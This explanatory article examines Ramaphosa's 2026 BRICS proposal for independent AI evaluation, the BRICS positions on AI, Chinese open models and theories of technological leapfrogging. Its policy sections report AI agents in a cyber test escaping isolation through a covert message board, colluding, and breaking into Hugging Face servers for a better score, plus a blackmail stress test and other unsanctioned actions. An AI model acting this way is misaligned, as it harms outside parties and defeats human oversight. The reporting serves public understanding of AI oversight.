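# South Africa, the Global South and AI: risk warnings and hopes of leapfrogging

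## What did Ramaphosa ask for in New Delhi, and why then?

On 13 September 2026 Cyril Ramaphosa, the president of South Africa, told a summit of large emerging economies in New Delhi that governments should listen to the warnings from developers of artificial intelligence (AI). He proposed an international mechanism to evaluate AI scientifically, along with investment in poorer countries' ability to use and build the technology. Many governments in those countries hope that AI will let them leapfrog, that is, adopt a newer technology without first building the older one, as some countries adopted mobile phones without ever having many landlines. Ramaphosa presented evaluation and investment as a single request, but the two aims may conflict, because checking AI first could delay its adoption.

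AI was one of several subjects Ramaphosa raised that day. His *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth* began with climate disasters, the energy transition and the processing of minerals in the countries that mine them. He then turned to vaccines, farming, the New Development Bank and trade in local currencies, according to *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), a report by SAnews, the South African government's news agency.

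### BRICS, the Global South and frontier models

The summit was the eighteenth of BRICS, a group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have since become full members, bringing the total to eleven, according to the Presidency's *President Ramaphosa to participate in 18th BRICS Summit in India*. South Africa joined after the four founders and attended its first summit in Sanya, China. Ramaphosa recalled this in his *Statement by President Cyril Ramaphosa during the BRICS Summit Open Plenary Session* in Kazan, Russia, when the group had nine members. At the 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, his *Intervention by President Cyril Ramaphosa on Multilateralism, Economic-Financial Affairs and Artificial Intelligence* described the group as nearly half of the world's population and over a third of its economic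 output. The members have very different stakes in AI. Chinese companies build some of the world's strongest models, while Ethiopia is among the world's poorer countries.

BRICS claims to speak for much of the Global South, a political name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The term includes India and China, although both lie entirely north of the equator. Global South countries share a complaint about who makes international rules. In his *Welcome remarks by BRICS Chair, President Cyril Ramaphosa at the BRICS-Africa Outreach*, Ramaphosa linked the purpose of BRICS to the Bandung Conference of 1955, where Asian and African states demanded a greater voice for developing countries.

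The session's title included the phrase "inclusive growth", which means economic growth whose gains reach poor people and poor countries. Ramaphosa said this growth depends on dealing with poverty and inequality while responding to climate change and rapid advances in AI. He therefore raised the dangers of AI as a matter of development policy.

The dangers he had in mind come mostly from frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Evaluating such a model means testing it in a planned way. Testers may want to know what it can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended computer network, how it behaves when nobody is steering it, or whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. When they measure what a model can do, they often turn its safeguards down, because they learn little about its abilities if it refuses every dangerous request. An evaluation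 is independent when the testers do not answer to the developer.

### July to September 2026

One such evaluation had gone badly wrong that summer. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in software. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, and kept them inside isolated virtual computers. The only thing the agents could reach outside was an internal server from which they could install software packages.

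OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed. In May, during earlier training runs, agents had discovered that they could leave notes for each other on that server, and later that month that they could reach the internet through it. Staff rebuilt the server in early July after an outage, which happened to wipe the notes, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never answered correctly made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Stuck agents began to look for the answers on other companies' computers. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had left exposed online. Over the following days agents combined such credentials with previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging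 Face's servers.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that the agents were its own and went public the next day, calling the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). The agents seem to have acted only to get a better score. Fortune (2026) reported that Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, described the behaviour as score-seeking and saw no longer-term scheme in it.

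OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks and tightening its security, it announced on 18 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and the company's largest planned training run remained on hold afterwards. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had a similar problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had counted 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber testing, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

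The day before Ramaphosa spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can catch up. He also asked for independent auditors. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed within hours (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Amodei warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports his departure and a petition to the US government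 by more than 1,000 AI workers.

Some South African coverage combined these events with a different kind of evidence. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Ramaphosa warns against 'reckless' AI approach*, wrote of models escaping test environments "to hack companies or blackmail people". The hacking happened to a real company, but the blackmail comes from an Anthropic stress test of 16 models. Researchers invented a workplace, gave each model a motive and an opportunity, and watched whether it would threaten a fictional employee. Such a test can show what a model might do under pressure, but it is a bad basis for estimating how often models behave that way outside contrived scenarios. The Hugging Face break-in also began in a test, with safeguards turned down, so it doesn't show how OpenAI's public products behave. Still, it harmed an outside company, and nobody at OpenAI had set out to provoke such an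 attack. It therefore deserves more weight than the blackmail result when a government decides how worried to be.

### The argument of the speech

Ramaphosa mentioned neither case in his remarks on AI, and any claim that the break-in prompted them would be a guess. The developers' influence is clearer because he cited them. *Ramaphosa urges caution on AI advancements, echoing developers* (Metelerkamp, 2026) compares the speech with the executives' calls for a slowdown, and the timing makes that comparison reasonable.

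Ramaphosa started with the benefits. He said AI could bring "a new era of productivity and human progress" and, if people used it effectively and responsibly, could help reduce poverty, inequality and underdevelopment. He said it was showing the potential to transform medicine, education, scientific discovery and agriculture, but he gave no figures or examples.

Ramaphosa then told the other leaders that the people building the most powerful AI systems were warning of cyber attacks, help for anyone developing a biological weapon, AI acting on its own, manipulation, mass surveillance, lost jobs and systems that humans might struggle to control. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. The events of July bear directly on cyber attacks and AI acting on its own, and give some reason to worry about control, but they have no bearing on biological weapons or jobs. A country can also face job losses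 and surveillance from ordinary AI products, long before anybody builds a system that escapes control. Ramaphosa returned to jobs in a November newsletter, naming farming, retail, manufacturing, customer service and administrative support as sectors that AI is disrupting, according to SAnews' *SA to harness the AI revolution for inclusive growth and jobs* (2026).

The two lists led to his best-known line: "We should therefore neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly." He said leaders had a duty to ensure that "human governance advances as rapidly as artificial intelligence itself". They could do this by speeding up governance or slowing down AI. Amodei had asked for a slowdown a day earlier, but Ramaphosa did not, and the measures he went on to propose all concern governance. The difference matters for a country hoping to leapfrog, because a worldwide slowdown would delay better models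 everywhere, while outside checks on a few companies might delay them very little.

Ramaphosa did endorse Amodei's older position, agreeing that AI companies should be subject to "formal external checks, audits and government authority". Amodei had set this out in June in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to saanyaojha's summary in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, he asked for compulsory third-party testing of the most powerful models before release, covering cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI research. He also wanted the government to have the power to block or revoke the release of a model that fails. "Authority" is the strongest word in Ramaphosa's sentence because it suggests a power to forbid. The Express Tribune's *South Africa's president calls for independent AI oversight mechanism under BRICS* (2026) reports that he used the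 word aloud as well as in the written text. SAnews used the weaker word "oversight" in its paraphrase.

Ramaphosa supported the point by comparing AI with aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and finance, which all affect human safety and well-being and, he argued, already work under outside supervision of this sort. In the first three, a company generally needs permission from an authority that can refuse it before flying passengers in a new aircraft, selling a new medicine or starting a reactor. Bank supervisors can demand records and restrict a bank that takes on too much risk. The comparison is good support for the principle that a producer should not be the only judge of its own product, but it is weaker as a model for what he proposed next. An aviation authority is backed by national law, and engineers have had decades to agree on what to measure. BRICS has no such law, and the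 methods for testing frontier models are still new and unsettled.

It was also awkward for a president from the Global South to rest his case on the word of an American chief executive. When Amodei published the June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules in order to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. A country that fears dependence on a handful of foreign companies has more reason than most to ask whether the warning is self-serving. Even a self-serving warning can be right, however. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion on its own servers, and OpenAI had no commercial reason to want its agents caught breaking into another company. The sensible response to claims from interested parties is to have someone else check them, which is close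 to what Ramaphosa then proposed.

### The five parts of the proposal

He put the proposal to BRICS in two sentences. In substance they contain five things:

1. an international mechanism, which BRICS would establish, for the independent scientific evaluation of AI;
2. principles of meaningful human control;
3. compulsory reporting of serious incidents;
4. safeguards that become stronger as AI becomes more capable;
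5. investment, at the same time, in sovereign AI capacity for developing economies.

Only the evaluation mechanism would be a new institution. Ramaphosa described the other four items as support for it. Fourteen months earlier in Rio, he had asked BRICS for what Khumalo (2025), in *Call for inclusive multilateralism*, called "technology with humanity". The New Delhi list is more concrete than that, but it is still an outline. The unusually well-documented July break-in helps show how much would have to be settled for each part.

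Ramaphosa did not specify whether his mechanism would evaluate released models, models still inside the laboratory, or both. Amodei's scheme calls for tests before a company releases a model. Such tests would have missed the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Ramaphosa also did not specify whose models his mechanism would cover. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, and the United States is not in BRICS.

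Independence also needs defining. After the break-in, OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research's chief scientist spend six days on its premises. They published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first message board in May and the days up to 19 July when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI limited the period they could examine. The investigators did not answer to OpenAI, but they depended on it for access, and a BRICS body without legal powers would depend on developers in the same way.

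Ramaphosa called for human control but did not define it. Diplomats have used the phrase "meaningful human control" for years in talks on autonomous weapons, where it usually means that a person must understand what a machine is about to do and be able to stop it. People at OpenAI could in principle have stopped the company's agents, but they did not know what they were about to do. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another agent told it to go ahead. A principle requiring a human to be in charge would have helped only if it also required someone to watch closely enough to notice what the agents were doing.

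A duty to report incidents depends on which incidents count as serious and when the reporting deadline starts to run. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The people on duty decided that the evaluation could continue. A strict rule would have required the company to file a report that day, two weeks before the worst of the break-in, while a looser one would have required nothing until an outside company was hurt. METR has asked for something close to the strict version, The Decoder reported, with companies logging such incidents systematically and independent researchers investigating the most serious ones, or at least reviewing the investigation. Ramaphosa did not say who should receive the reports, and the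 South African government would learn little from reports sent only to Washington.

The idea that safeguards should rise with capability is the least controversial of the five, since developers already say they support it. OpenAI runs evaluations such as ExploitGym partly to decide what protection a model needs before release. But somebody has to set the capability levels at which stronger protection becomes compulsory, and Ramaphosa left that open. In the July case, OpenAI had deliberately switched off some protections during testing, which suggests that the levels would have to apply then too.

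Ramaphosa's remaining request was for money for sovereign AI capacity, meaning a country's own ability to run, adapt, test or build AI. This includes computing power, data, skilled people and the institutions that employ them. He did not say in New Delhi which of these he wanted, or how much, but his other speeches suggest how ambitious he is. Two days earlier, at the BRICS Business Forum, he had rejected a future in which Africa supplies minerals "while value addition and manufacturing take place elsewhere", according to SAnews' *President Ramaphosa calls on BRICS to reshape global economic patterns* (2026). In November he took a delegation to Silicon Valley and applied the same reasoning to AI, saying South Africa must not become "merely consumers of these technologies that are controlled elsewhere". SAnews' *President Ramaphosa calls for homegrown AI innovation* (2026) adds that he wants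 the country to have its own enterprises and intellectual property, which goes well beyond being able to test other people's models.

Ramaphosa wanted this investment to be "simultaneous" with the safety work. Poorer countries would not have to wait for capacity until AI was safe, or put off the safety work until they had caught up. He gave no reason for linking the two, but there are two possible ones. It may be a bargain in which developing countries support controls on a technology they do not own in exchange for the means to share in it. Or it may be a practical necessity, because a country without computing power and trained staff cannot test a frontier model, judge someone else's test or tell whether an incident report is complete. If it is a bargain, a government short of money could drop either caution or development and keep the other. That would be harder if it is a necessity, because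 some of the spending on capacity would also be spending on safety. The overlap is only partial, since a laboratory able to evaluate models needs far less than an industry able to build them.

Ramaphosa did not propose a budget for the mechanism or the investment, or say who should pay for them. He also did not say what should happen if the evaluators found a model dangerous, such as whether they would publish a warning, advise member states against using it or ask its developer to withdraw it. The "government authority" he had praised in Amodei's scheme includes a power to block a model, but his own proposal includes no such power.

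The speech left so much open that listeners could take from it what suited them. *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted the five parts almost in full but omitted the list of dangers that preceded them. Ramaphosa had made room for the Chinese view by also welcoming President Xi Jinping's plan for a BRICS "AI ecosystem". He also spoke too late for the leaders' joint declaration, which they had adopted the day before, on 12 September. Their next summit is in China in 2027, according to SAnews' *BRICS Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

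## What did the other BRICS governments want from AI?

The leaders approved their joint text on Saturday 12 September, the day before Ramaphosa spoke about AI. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced its unanimous adoption in his closing remarks to a session on global governance, according to IANS's *New Delhi Declaration gives clear direction to shared resolve* (2026). Officials normally negotiate such a text well in advance, and India had held more than 400 meetings and events in 30 cities as that year's chair, according to the full Chinese text, BRICS's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026). The declaration is therefore better evidence of what all eleven members could agree on before Ramaphosa spoke, most of which concerned growth, than of a rejection of his evaluation mechanism.

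### The New Delhi Declaration on AI

The BRICS leaders recognised that AI offers "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development, according to Guangming Online's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) reports that they wanted governments to cooperate on improving access to AI resources, promoting trustworthy technology, supporting AI science and reducing potential risks. They called this cooperation essential to a fair and prosperous future for all countries, especially those of the Global South.

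The declaration mentions risk as one item in a list of aims. Where the leaders were more specific, they mostly addressed familiar problems. They encouraged joint cyber exercises for the financial sector and the safe, ethical use of AI in education. They wanted fair payment for the owners of creative work, including work that companies use to train AI. They also recognised a risk that AI models will misuse or misrepresent cultures that are poorly covered in the training data. All of these issues matter to developing countries, but they are very different from the risk of AI agents breaking into another company's servers.

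The hopes were more concrete. The leaders thought AI could help run electricity grids, fit renewable power into them and prepare for health emergencies. They praised a BRICS centre that helps manufacturers, including small firms, adopt digital production methods, and they welcomed a discussion paper on AI and the green economy. People who speak of leapfrogging have these kinds of uses in mind. But in diplomacy, "welcoming" or "noting" something commits nobody to spend money on it.

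Chinese state media made the text look even more hopeful. BRICS's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026), the summary in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, keeps the opportunities and the praise for an AI conference in Shanghai but leaves out the line about reducing risks and the leaders' congratulations to India on its own AI summit in February. Xinhua's English report, which Guangming Online republished, has only one sentence on AI, about opportunities.

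The BRICS position on AI seems to have changed little between May and the leaders' statement in September. BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, and spoke in very similar terms to the leaders about AI's opportunities and access to AI resources, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*.

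In paragraph 15 of the declaration, the BRICS leaders did take note of another proposal for an expert body, an international panel on inequality put forward by South Africa and Brazil. Taking note is about the weakest form of recognition, but it puts a proposal on the record. The evaluation mechanism would need at least that much in a later declaration before anyone could call it a BRICS position.

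### The agreement from 2025

The leaders also committed in New Delhi to implementing the statement on AI governance that they had agreed on in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, when Brazil was chair. Because that statement deals only with AI, it is a better guide to the group's views than a few passages in a long declaration.

The BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which does not cover military AI, begins by describing AI as an opportunity for "a more equitable future". The leaders asserted every country's right to benefit from AI, develop it and regulate it at home. They wanted fewer financial barriers to research and easier access to the technology and its "critical components", which presumably include advanced chips. They also warned against technical standards that keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market.

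Several of Ramaphosa's requests have a precedent in the statement, although the match is often loose.

| Ramaphosa's request in 2026 | Closest passage in the 2025 statement |
|---|---|
| An international mechanism for scientific evaluation | Support for a UN scientific panel on AI; independent audits to catch discriminatory bias |
| Meaningful human control | "Ultimate authority and oversight from humans" |
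| Compulsory reporting of serious incidents | None |
| Safeguards that rise with capability | A "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence, with no levels or triggers |
| Investment in sovereign AI capacity | Support for research, skills, infrastructure, finance and technology transfer |

Ramaphosa's requests matched the BRICS governments' existing agreement most closely on investment and human control. They matched it least on requiring developers to report their accidents and to strengthen their safeguards as their models improve. On those two points, he was asking the group to go beyond what it had already agreed.

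Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Executives such as Amodei worry that people will lose control of such systems. In their 2025 statement, the BRICS leaders worried instead that a few actors would own them, which could deepen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence". They wanted developers to work on AGI ethically and responsibly, partly so that it could speed up growth in poorer countries. Elsewhere in the statement they promised to address "both immediate and long-term risks" in accordance with national policies, which leaves each government free to decide what the risks are.

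The statement also covers risks from AI, including fraud, computer attacks, fake video, job losses and the possibility that people who rely too heavily on AI will become worse at thinking for themselves. But it doesn't cite any of them as a reason to hold back the most capable models.

In the statement, the leaders wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and wrote that fragmentation and duplication "must be avoided at all costs". Any member that disliked the idea of a new BRICS evaluation body could quote that sentence against Ramaphosa, since the body looks like duplication. South Africa could reasonably answer that the UN's scientific panel assesses existing research and does not test models, so nobody at the UN is doing the job he described. The statement also accepts a supporting role for regional frameworks.

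### Xi's offer of open models

China brought concrete proposals to the summit. President Xi Jinping spoke at both leaders' sessions, Xinhuanet's *学习进行时丨让新兴技术照亮共同繁荣之路* (2026) reported. He offered the other members an initiative on AI and "new industrialisation", a BRICS open-source AI community, help with large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and training for their people. New industrialisation is a Chinese policy term for modernising industry with digital technology. In the declaration, the leaders praised exchanges on the subject through their industrial centre.

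Access to open-weight models is probably the most valuable part for a poorer country. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model. People often call such models open source, although many developers keep the training data and much of the training method private. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

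Suppose South Africa's health department wanted an AI assistant for nurses. With a closed American model, the department would send each question to the developer's servers and pay for each answer, and the developer could raise the price or withdraw the service. With an open-weight model, the department could keep patients' records on its own machines, and no foreign company could switch off the copy it had downloaded. A local university could also train the model further on isiZulu or Sesotho.

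Much of the dependence would remain. The department would still need chips, electricity and engineers, and large models need a lot of expensive chips. It would rely on the developer for the next version, which matters when models improve within months. It could not easily find out what data the model was trained on, or remove every political restriction the developer had built in. People also learn much less about building models from running one than from training one. Free weights can help Ramaphosa get the home-grown AI companies he wants only if local firms use them to build products that customers will pay for.

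Open weights also affect the safety half of his proposal, making independent evaluation easier but enforcement harder. OpenAI's outside investigators depended on the company for access, whereas a BRICS laboratory could download a Chinese model and test it for as long as it liked. But once people have downloaded a model, no authority can recall it, and a skilled user can train away many of its safeguards. The developer can't see what happens on other people's computers, so it may have no incidents to report. If Ramaphosa wants both outside authority and open models, the important checks have to come before publication.

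### Beijing's own restrictions

On 16 October, a month after Ramaphosa welcomed Xi's plan, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that open-source releases or research papers have already made public, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

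The draft doesn't contradict Xi's offer outright. South Africans could still use Chinese chatbots and download models that are already public. But a government with few AI engineers might prefer to have a Chinese company install and maintain a strong model in a local data centre, which may be its most realistic way to host one. Under the draft, that could require Beijing's permission.

The open-source exemption is also limited, because it protects only what is already public. Simplified licensing for open-source exports suggests that officials would keep some say over future releases that involve the listed technologies. The BRICS open-source community might then receive new Chinese models only as long as Chinese companies wanted to publish them and Beijing let them. That arrangement would be looser and cheaper than renting a closed model from an American company, but it would still mean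 depending on decisions made elsewhere, which Ramaphosa says he wants to escape.

### India's third way, and Brazil

India had its own reasons to be careful about Xi's offer. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) presented it as a reminder of why Delhi prefers a "third way" between Washington and Beijing, which India had proposed at its AI Impact Summit in February. Ninety-one countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. That declaration is separate from the BRICS text, which has far fewer signatories.

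The February summit was part of a series that Britain started in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. The change from "safety" to "impact" gives a fair idea of India's priorities. The summit's declaration stressed that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, and combined international cooperation with respect for national sovereignty. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* explained that the principles are voluntary and fall under seven themes, which the organisers called "chakras". Modi also spoke about protecting children online, according to TV BRICS's *Representatives of 91 countries and international organisations sign AI Impact Summit declaration*.

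The governments that hope to leapfrog with AI have twice acknowledged that it needs other things in place first. The signatories in February described dependable digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity as "essential conditions for deploying AI". The BRICS leaders had made the same point in Rio, adding digital inclusion.

A third way between the United States and China makes sense for India, which has a large software industry and enough influence to bargain with both. It would be harder for a small buyer such as Ethiopia, for which independence may just mean using some products from each. India's approach also requires very little of AI developers, because voluntary principles don't oblige them to test a model or delay a release.

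Brazil's contribution is easiest to see in the Rio statement, which it steered as chair. According to D'Auria's report for the Brazilian chairmanship, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva argued at the time for a "fair, inclusive, and equitable" governance model. Both his argument and the statement focused on who would have a voice and who would benefit. Egypt and Ethiopia, the other two African members, joined the consensus in New Delhi, but this is only weak evidence of what they would have chosen themselves, because every member had to be able to accept the text.

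BRICS scientists and legislators were also concerned about unequal access to AI. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026), which brings together the members' national academies, warned that a few countries and firms hold most AI capability and that this is widening the digital divide. On 27 October, representatives of the members' parliaments backed equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS (*BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI*, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper China Daily described BRICS as "pivotal" in making AI rules but put closing the development gap and the digital divide first among the group's tasks (*BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules*, 2026).

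### Does the West fear while the South hopes?

On 14 September, The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) contrasted a West that fears AI with "China and others" that see an immense opportunity. According to its summary line, developing countries hope to leapfrog "entire stages of technology development". This fairly describes the declaration's emphasis, since the leaders put opportunity first and did not ask anyone to slow down.

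In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, the Indian columnist MK (2026) complained in The Pioneer that BRICS leaders had discussed how to adopt AI while the people building it were calling its development reckless. He gave little weight to forecasts of human extinction and based his case on accidents. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, he cited an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is rare, about one run in 47,000, but companies run many tests, and each case affected an outside organisation that had not agreed to take part.

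His complaint is partly unfair because of the timing. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. IANS had the news of the declaration's adoption by about 5 p.m. that day in New Delhi, when it was 4:30 a.m. in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based. The leaders could hardly have answered his call in a text that officials had already negotiated. The complaint is fairer about the July break-in, which diplomats had known about for more than seven weeks.

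MK also did not mention Ramaphosa, who had spoken the day before the column appeared, though their proposals are very similar. MK wanted independent evaluators inside the frontier companies, with access to incident reports, and capability levels that would trigger more testing. He wanted India to combine this with wider access to AI, public computing power and models for local languages. The main difference is that MK would also allow a temporary halt if inspectors could verify it, and wanted India to start talks about one with the United States and China.

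So at least one president and one newspaper columnist in the Global South wanted both caution and access. The other half of the contrast is also weak, because most of the people who raised the alarm that weekend ran or had worked for American AI companies, and their warnings were not government policy. China gave preventing misuse as a reason for restricting some of its AI exports. It evidently sees dangers in AI but prefers to manage them through its own licensing officials.

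The BRICS governments have put many of their fears about AI in writing. Their main fear is that a few foreign companies and countries will control it, and they would prefer to solve this with wider access. Wider access does little about agents that break into computers or models that help someone make a biological weapon, and it could make both problems worse. South Africa shares the fear of exclusion and signed the same declaration as the other members, but Ramaphosa differed from their leaders in treating the AI developers' fears as South Africa's concern too.

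## What is leapfrogging, and when has it worked?

Politicians usually use "leapfrogging" to mean skipping a stage of technology. Economists also use it to mean a poorer country overtaking the richer one that used to lead. A country can skip a stage and benefit from it while still buying the technology from the same foreign companies. Ramaphosa's ambition for home-grown AI firms is closer to overtaking, which is much harder.

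### Why a latecomer might have an advantage

*Catching up in technology* (Perez and Soete, 1988) examines when a newcomer can most easily enter an industry, and *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target* (Pérez, 2001) restates its answer. A technology goes through four phases, from its first appearance to maturity. Poorer countries often enter in the last phase, when the work is routine enough for unskilled labour. By then factories are expensive, the market has almost stopped growing and there is little left to improve. In the middle phases, the pioneering companies hold most of the know-how, through patents and above all through experience.

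The best time to enter a new technology is at the beginning, when investment costs are fairly low and nobody has much experience. The science may be difficult, but early in a technological revolution much of it is publicly available, for example in universities. Experience with the old technology can even be a handicap, because it comes with ways of managing a company that no longer work.

Pérez cautioned that a newcomer still needs infrastructure and local customers who know what they want. She suggested that a country might first build these up with mature technologies. Her route to leapfrogging therefore includes some of the stages people hope to skip.

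*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains why a leading country might let a poorer one get ahead. In the model, two countries can produce food or manufactured goods. Workers get better at manufacturing with practice, but what they learn stays in their own country. The leader therefore keeps pulling ahead until somebody invents a new method for which the old experience is of little use.

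Suppose a worker in the leading country makes 60 units a day with the old method and earns $30, so each unit costs 50 cents in wages. A worker in the poorer country earns only $10 a day but, with little experience, makes 15 units, so each unit costs 67 cents. The poorer country can't compete, so it grows food.

Then a new method appears that lets a beginner in either country make 30 units a day. In the leading country each unit would cost $1, twice as much as with the old method, so no company there wants to switch. In the poorer country it would cost 33 cents. Companies there start manufacturing, and the competition pushes down wages in the leading country. The poorer country's workers improve quickly because the method is new, while the leader's workers have little left to learn about the old one.

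| Stage (invented numbers) | Leader's output per worker | Follower's output per worker | Leader's wage as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 60 | 15 | 3 |
| Follower adopts it | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Some years later | 62 | 50 | 1.24 |
| Follower has overtaken | 64 | 80 | 0.8 |

The first wage ratio depends on the share of income, *m*, that consumers spend on manufactured goods. If each country makes only one kind of good, the leader's wage is *m*/(1 − *m*) times the follower's, or 3 times when *m* is three quarters.

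The follower enters if its wage cost per unit of output, with beginners using the new method, is lower than the leader's with the old one. Here the follower pays 10/30, or about 0.33, per unit, and the leader pays 30/60, or 0.50. The follower overtakes when its output per worker with the new method passes the leader's with the old one. This is certain to happen eventually if the old method has a ceiling that the new one can rise above and the leader doesn't switch.

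Small changes to the example can prevent the leapfrog. If the leader's experience carried over to the new method, its workers would make 70 units a day from the start, and its companies would switch at once and keep their lead. If power cuts reduced a beginner's daily output in the poorer country from 30 units to 15, each unit would cost 67 cents and nobody there would adopt the method. Brezis and colleagues leave out this second problem by assuming that beginners do equally well in both countries, which is optimistic when one has unreliable electricity.

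Their historical examples are less encouraging for very poor countries than they may seem. Britain overtook the Netherlands, and the United States later overtook Britain, but by the figures they cite, Britain's income per person was already about two thirds of the Dutch level in 1700, and America's was about four fifths of the British level in 1820. They also thought in 1993 that Japan might be overtaking the United States, which did not happen. A well-informed government in a leading country can also pay companies to adopt a promising method before it becomes profitable.

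### What has to be there already

Steinmueller (2001), in *ICTs and the possibilities for leapfrogging by developing countries*, argued that a country needs four things before it can leapfrog with information and communication technologies (ICTs), such as computers and the internet. It needs people who can learn a technology and adapt it to local conditions, which economists call absorptive capacity. Its companies need access to equipment and know-how, which patents may block. They also need the other technologies that the new one depends on, and a way to reach customers and persuade them that the product works. Steinmueller thought this last requirement was the hardest for developing countries, many of which have small home markets.

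He was fairly optimistic about the first two. Somebody who wants to write software doesn't have to begin with the punched cards of the 1960s, and manuals and free software are easy to find online. Aditi Technologies, a company in Bangalore, went straight to computerised customer support by email and sold it to clients including Microsoft. But it had a founder who had worked at Microsoft, so it started with some experience.

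Steinmueller was more hopeful about using ICTs than about producing them. A factory can use cheap computers to track its stock or measure its output without knowing how to make one. The main difficulty is organisational, because managers have to give workers better information and let them act on it. He warned that companies in rich countries find this hard too.

These requirements are examples of complementary inputs, the things a technology needs in order to be useful. Lorries need roads, for example, and computers need steady electricity and people who can repair them. Whether a country benefits from lacking an older technology depends on whether the new technology competes with it or needs it. Mobile phones mostly competed with landlines, so the new networks found plenty of customers where landlines were scarce. But a shortage of electricity is simply a disadvantage for a country trying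 to adopt computers. Talk of skipping "entire stages", as The Irish Times put it, can hide this difference.

### Faster arrival, lighter use

Two centuries of data show that the arrival of a new technology is rarely enough. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied the spread of 25 technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries. They estimated how long each technology took to reach a country and how intensively people there then used it. They could separate the two because a late start and light use change the shape of a country's adoption curve differently.

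The delays before new technologies reach countries have become much shorter. They averaged 130 years for spinning machines, 49 for telephones, 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet. Delays fell faster in poorer countries than in the West, so the gap in arrival times narrowed.

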